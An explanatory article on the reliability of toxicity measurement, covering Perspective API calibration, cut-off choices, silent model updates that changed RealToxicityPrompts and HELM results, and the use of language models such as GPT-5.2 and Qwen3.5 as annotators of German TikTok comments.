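But according to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments. Suppose that a score s is an accurate probability in such a dataset. In a collection where the prevalence is p, and toxic and harmless comments otherwise look the same as before, the probability becomes

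s × p / (s × p + (1 − s) × (1 − p)).

A comment that scores 0.7 has a 70% chance of being toxic if half of all comments are toxic, 21% if a tenth are, and 2% if one in a hundred is. Adding up the raw scores in an ordinary collection, where toxic comments are rare, therefore gives a much too high estimate of how many comments are toxic.

Vidgen and colleagues found such a gap in the tweets to British candidates, where a Perspective score of about 0.7 corresponded to a probability of only 0.2 that most of the five annotators would call the tweet toxic. Each of the five annotators also called tweets toxic less often than the scores suggested, so the voting rule was not the only cause. Recalibrating the scores reduced the Brier score, the average squared error of a probability, from 0.25 to 0.06 on tweets held out for testing.

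The length of a post can also affect its score. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text. An insult after that point could not raise the score, so a site where people write long comments might look less toxic than it is.

### Cut-offs and borrowed definitions

Most researchers turn the scores into yes-or-no labels. Hartmann and colleagues report that researchers chose cut-offs study by study and often did not publish them. The effect of the cut-off is easiest to see in small groups of posts. Ivan Lewis, one of the British candidates, received about 3,700 tweets during the campaign. Vidgen and colleagues counted ten toxic ones with a cut-off of 0.7 and two with 0.8. The cut-off also changed the dates on which he appeared to have received abuse. For Diane Abbott, who received 126,000 tweets, a cut-off of 0.8 gave much the same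 pattern over time as the recalibrated scores.

Human labels can help in choosing a cut-off. *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022) compared every Perspective score at every cut-off with crowd labels for 16,000 Reddit comments. Only the severe toxicity score reached a precision of 0.75, at a cut-off of 0.9. Using that score and cut-off limits false accusations, which is important in a study of individual accounts. It is less suitable for estimating the total amount of toxicity, because a strict cut-off usually misses many toxic comments.

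Choosing a different cut-off cannot fix a score that measures something other than what a study is about. Some of the studies that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed use the toxicity score to support claims about hate speech or political incivility without mentioning that these differ from toxicity. The reviewers cite a 2025 study in which Gervais and colleagues compared Perspective's scores for tweets by members of the US Congress with human judgments of incivility. The best F1 at any cut-off was 0.33. Studies that use the score to measure hate speech probably overestimate it, because a rude comment that attacks no group can get a high toxicity score.

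Wu and Resnick used Perspective with more safeguards to compare news discussions on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube in 2022. They collected five votes on each of about 3,500 comments from August 2021 and used the majority vote as the label. Then, for each platform, they estimated what share of comments at each Perspective score had a toxic majority. They took equal numbers of comments about each news story from the three platforms, so that a platform would not look more toxic just because its users discussed more divisive stories.

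The calibrated estimates for the year were 12.9% on YouTube, 9.4% on Twitter and 7.8% on Reddit. Uncorrected estimates were far too high on all three platforms. The order of Twitter and Reddit is less certain than these averages imply. Towards the end of 2022, Twitter was more toxic than Reddit if the calibration curve was assumed to have stayed stable, but less toxic if the class-conditional densities were. The researchers found that this choice of assumption affected the results much more than sampling error did. The percentages also depend on the majority rule. Counting a comment as toxic after a single objection would raise the calibrated rate on every platform, and could change the gaps between platforms if objections were more scattered on one than on another.

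### When the classifier changes

Jigsaw updated Perspective's models without telling users about every change, and researchers could not keep using an old version. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences from web pages. Researchers give a language model the first part of a sentence and score its continuation for toxicity. The collection's creators had used Perspective to pick 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale.

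Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same texts in February 2023, keeping the cut-off of 0.5. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. By the researchers' published counts, the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, though they report it as 49%. Only about 5,200 full sentences remained in the top quarter of the toxicity scale.

Many of the changes look like improvements. The toxicity score for a sentence about an Indonesian football club whose name resembles an English sexual term fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for a question about internet-connected devices fell from 0.78 to 0.02. Scores rose sharply for several prompts with swear words inside longer words. The new scores may well be more accurate, but they are not comparable with the old ones.

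The rescoring also changed the order of language models in HELM, a public benchmark that used these prompts. Its maintainers had scored each model when they added it, so the table mixed results from different versions of Perspective. After rescoring, the share of toxic continuations changed for 13 of the 37 models, and 24 models changed rank. The share for OpenAI's text-curie-001 fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%, but many models had similar results, so it moved from 35th to 23rd place, where first place is the least toxic.

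The change came from the classifier, not from consolidating the votes differently. The texts and the cut-off were the same, and nobody voted on the prompts at either date. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes the replacement Jigsaw had been preparing. It reads text byte by byte instead of using a fixed vocabulary, and its training set had 38 million labelled records, mostly in English. Jigsaw may also have changed how it made the labels, but it has not published enough about the annotation for outsiders to check.

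In Jigsaw's own tests on English comments, the new model scored 0.977 and the existing service 0.974. An update can change published counts even if the classifier performs about as well as before on a standard test. If all toxicity scores fall but comments stay in nearly the same order, fewer comments pass a fixed cut-off.

Wu and Resnick's data separate the two causes more clearly. In May 2022, they noticed that Perspective had begun to give many comments much lower scores. They still had their human labels from 2021, so they could use the same majority votes to draw a calibration curve for the new version. With a stable calibration curve, the estimates before and after the switch were similar, while the uncorrected ones dropped at once. A labelled sample can therefore correct for retraining, but it cannot remove the effect of the voting rule, because that rule determines the labels used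 for the correction.

Perspective will close on 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another service. After that, nobody will be able to score new text with it or rescore old text. Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers will be able to compare a replacement with Perspective on the same material. The archive contains identifiers but not the texts, so some posts may be impossible to recover. It also preserves only one version of the scores, so researchers cannot use it to determine which version an older study used.

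### Filtering training text and grading the result

Developers have used the Perspective classifier both to filter training text and to score what finished models write. Hartmann and colleagues argue that this makes the classifier's errors hard to see, because the same errors affect both the model and its score.

A filter with the recall and precision of the Wikipedia classifier removes 63 of every 100 attacks and leaves 37. It also removes 37 harmless comments, since false alarms and misses are equal in number at that cut-off. When run again on the remaining text, the classifier flags nothing, although 37 attacks are still there. If a language model trained on this text learns to write insults of the kind that the filter missed, the same classifier will probably miss them again. The model's output will still not score exactly zero, because the model does not simply copy its training text.

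A toxicity score only measures whether a model's output looks toxic, so it cannot show what the model loses when filtering removes harmless text. Perspective flags African American English and posts about LGBTQ people too often, so filtering removes a larger share of this material than of other harmless text. Hartmann and colleagues warn that models may then understand these communities less well.

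The voting rule used to label a classifier's training data affects both filtering and grading. If one vote is enough to label a comment offensive, a filter trained on those labels would remove more text, including many comments that most people accept. A filter trained on labels that require a unanimous vote would leave most disputed insults in place, and a grader trained on the same labels would not count them as offensive.

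Classifier errors can also add up when a measure combines scores from many texts. A common measure for RealToxicityPrompts is the probability that at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt scores above 0.5. If a model never writes anything toxic, but the classifier wrongly scores 1% of its continuations above 0.5, independently of one another, this probability is 1 − 0.99²⁵ = 22%. With a false-positive rate of 2%, it is 40%. Two classifiers whose false-positive rates differ by one percentage point can therefore differ by more than 17 points on this measure.

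The effect of the full loop, from filtering training text to grading a model's output, has been argued for more than measured. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their case rests on their literature review and qualitative evidence. To test it directly, researchers could train the same language model on text filtered under different rules and have people judge the output.

### Language models as annotators

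Researchers increasingly use language models to label posts directly, because this can cost less and produce better classifiers. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, a 2026 study of German TikTok comments, labelling 25,974 comments with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $28, while paying six crowd workers to label 5,000 comments cost $416. Classifiers trained on all the GPT-5.2 labels did better than those trained on the human labels, including when the researchers scored them against vote shares instead of majority labels.

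The comments came from the TikTok accounts of six German political parties. The researchers tried two prompts for identifying comments hostile to immigrants. The first asked separately whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays these groups negatively. A comment counted as hostile only if both answers were yes. The second asked for a single overall judgment.

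| Model and prompt | Hostile comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, two questions | 5,651 | 21.8% |
| GPT-5.2, one question | 7,847 | 30.2% |
| Qwen3.5 with reasoning, two questions | 7,961 | 30.6% |
| Qwen3.5 without reasoning, two questions | 8,315 | 32.0% |

Changing only the prompt raised GPT-5.2's count by 39%. The prompt had the same kind of effect on the total as a voting rule, even though there were no votes and no chosen cut-off. Requiring two yes answers works somewhat like requiring two votes, since a no to either question keeps a comment out of the class. People were also sensitive to the question. Their agreement was very low in a first trial with a single question (Fleiss' kappa of 0.175). After the split into two questions, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.43 to 0.49.

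These percentages also depend on which comments are included. An earlier language model had reduced 277,902 comments to the 25,974 about immigration. Hostile comments make up 2.0% of the whole collection with the first prompt and 2.8% with the second. To check the filtering, the researchers had GPT-5.2 judge 500 of the excluded comments, and it found none about immigration. That result is still compatible with up to about 0.6% of the excluded comments, or some 1,500, being about immigration.

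Crowd workers labelled 21.7% of the test comments hostile, close to GPT-5.2's 21.8%, but this does not establish that the crowd and the model would give the same prevalence. The researchers had enriched the comments for human labelling so that 40% were hostile according to the one-question prompt, compared with 30.2% of the full pool. If the workers found hostility only among the comments flagged by that prompt, their rate for the full pool would be about 16%. The true human rate probably lies between 16% and 21.7%.

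The totals also give a minimum for how often labels change with the language model or the prompt. With the two-question prompt, Qwen3.5 labeled 2,310 more comments hostile than GPT-5.2 did, so the two must have given different labels to at least 8.9% of the pool. Changing the prompt must have changed GPT-5.2's labels for at least 8.5% of the pool. The real figures are higher if some labels changed in the opposite direction, because opposite changes cancel out in the totals.

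Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, try to explain such disagreements between annotators, human or machine. They record which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, appear in each text, and fit a simple model for each annotator that predicts "unsafe" from the concepts present. The simple models predicted language models' labels with more than 80% accuracy. Comparing them can show, for example, that one annotator treats any mention of a weapon as unsafe while another does not.

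The researchers distinguish mistakes in carrying out the task, unclear policy wording and real differences in values. For instance, a ban on "offensive language" does not specify whether a text may quote such language for teaching. A language model will still give an answer, which in effect depends on its training if the prompt does not cover the case. Clearer wording can make the answers more consistent, but someone still has to choose which interpretation to adopt.

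### Can a model stand in for several annotators?

A single yes-or-no answer from a language model contains no vote share. Reiter and colleagues found that a model gives nearly the same labels each time, so five answers from one model do not replace votes from five people.

Using several models adds variety, but their disagreements may not resemble people's. In the TikTok study, both versions of Qwen3.5 and the one-question version of GPT-5.2 led to classifiers that flagged comments about border control and economic competition too often. A vote among three such models could produce a confident majority for a label that most human annotators would reject. Asking a model to predict how many people would object is more promising, though Bazaid and Zubiaga found that this helped a large model but not most of the smaller ones.

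Researchers therefore still need human votes to check a model against. The TikTok researchers also asked an expert to judge 120 of the test comments without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert agreed with the crowd majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. This supports using the majority as a standard for clear comments, but leaves more doubt about disputed ones. Wu and Resnick advise that a prevalence estimate for a new collection needs at least a small sample of human labels from a related one. They also suggest repeating the estimate with a second, independent classifier. If one correction method gives similar results with both classifiers, its assumption is more believable.

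Replacing Perspective with a language model does not by itself make results easier to repeat. Models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma take the definition of harmful content from the prompt, so a researcher can ask about hate speech instead of relying on a general toxicity score. But Hartmann and colleagues point out that researchers track prompt versions no more carefully than they tracked model versions. OpenAI's free moderation service has 13 fixed categories and offers a "latest" model name, and the company can change which model that name refers to. A researcher who uses the name in two different years could find a change in toxicity that comes only from an update, as Perspective's users did in May 2022.
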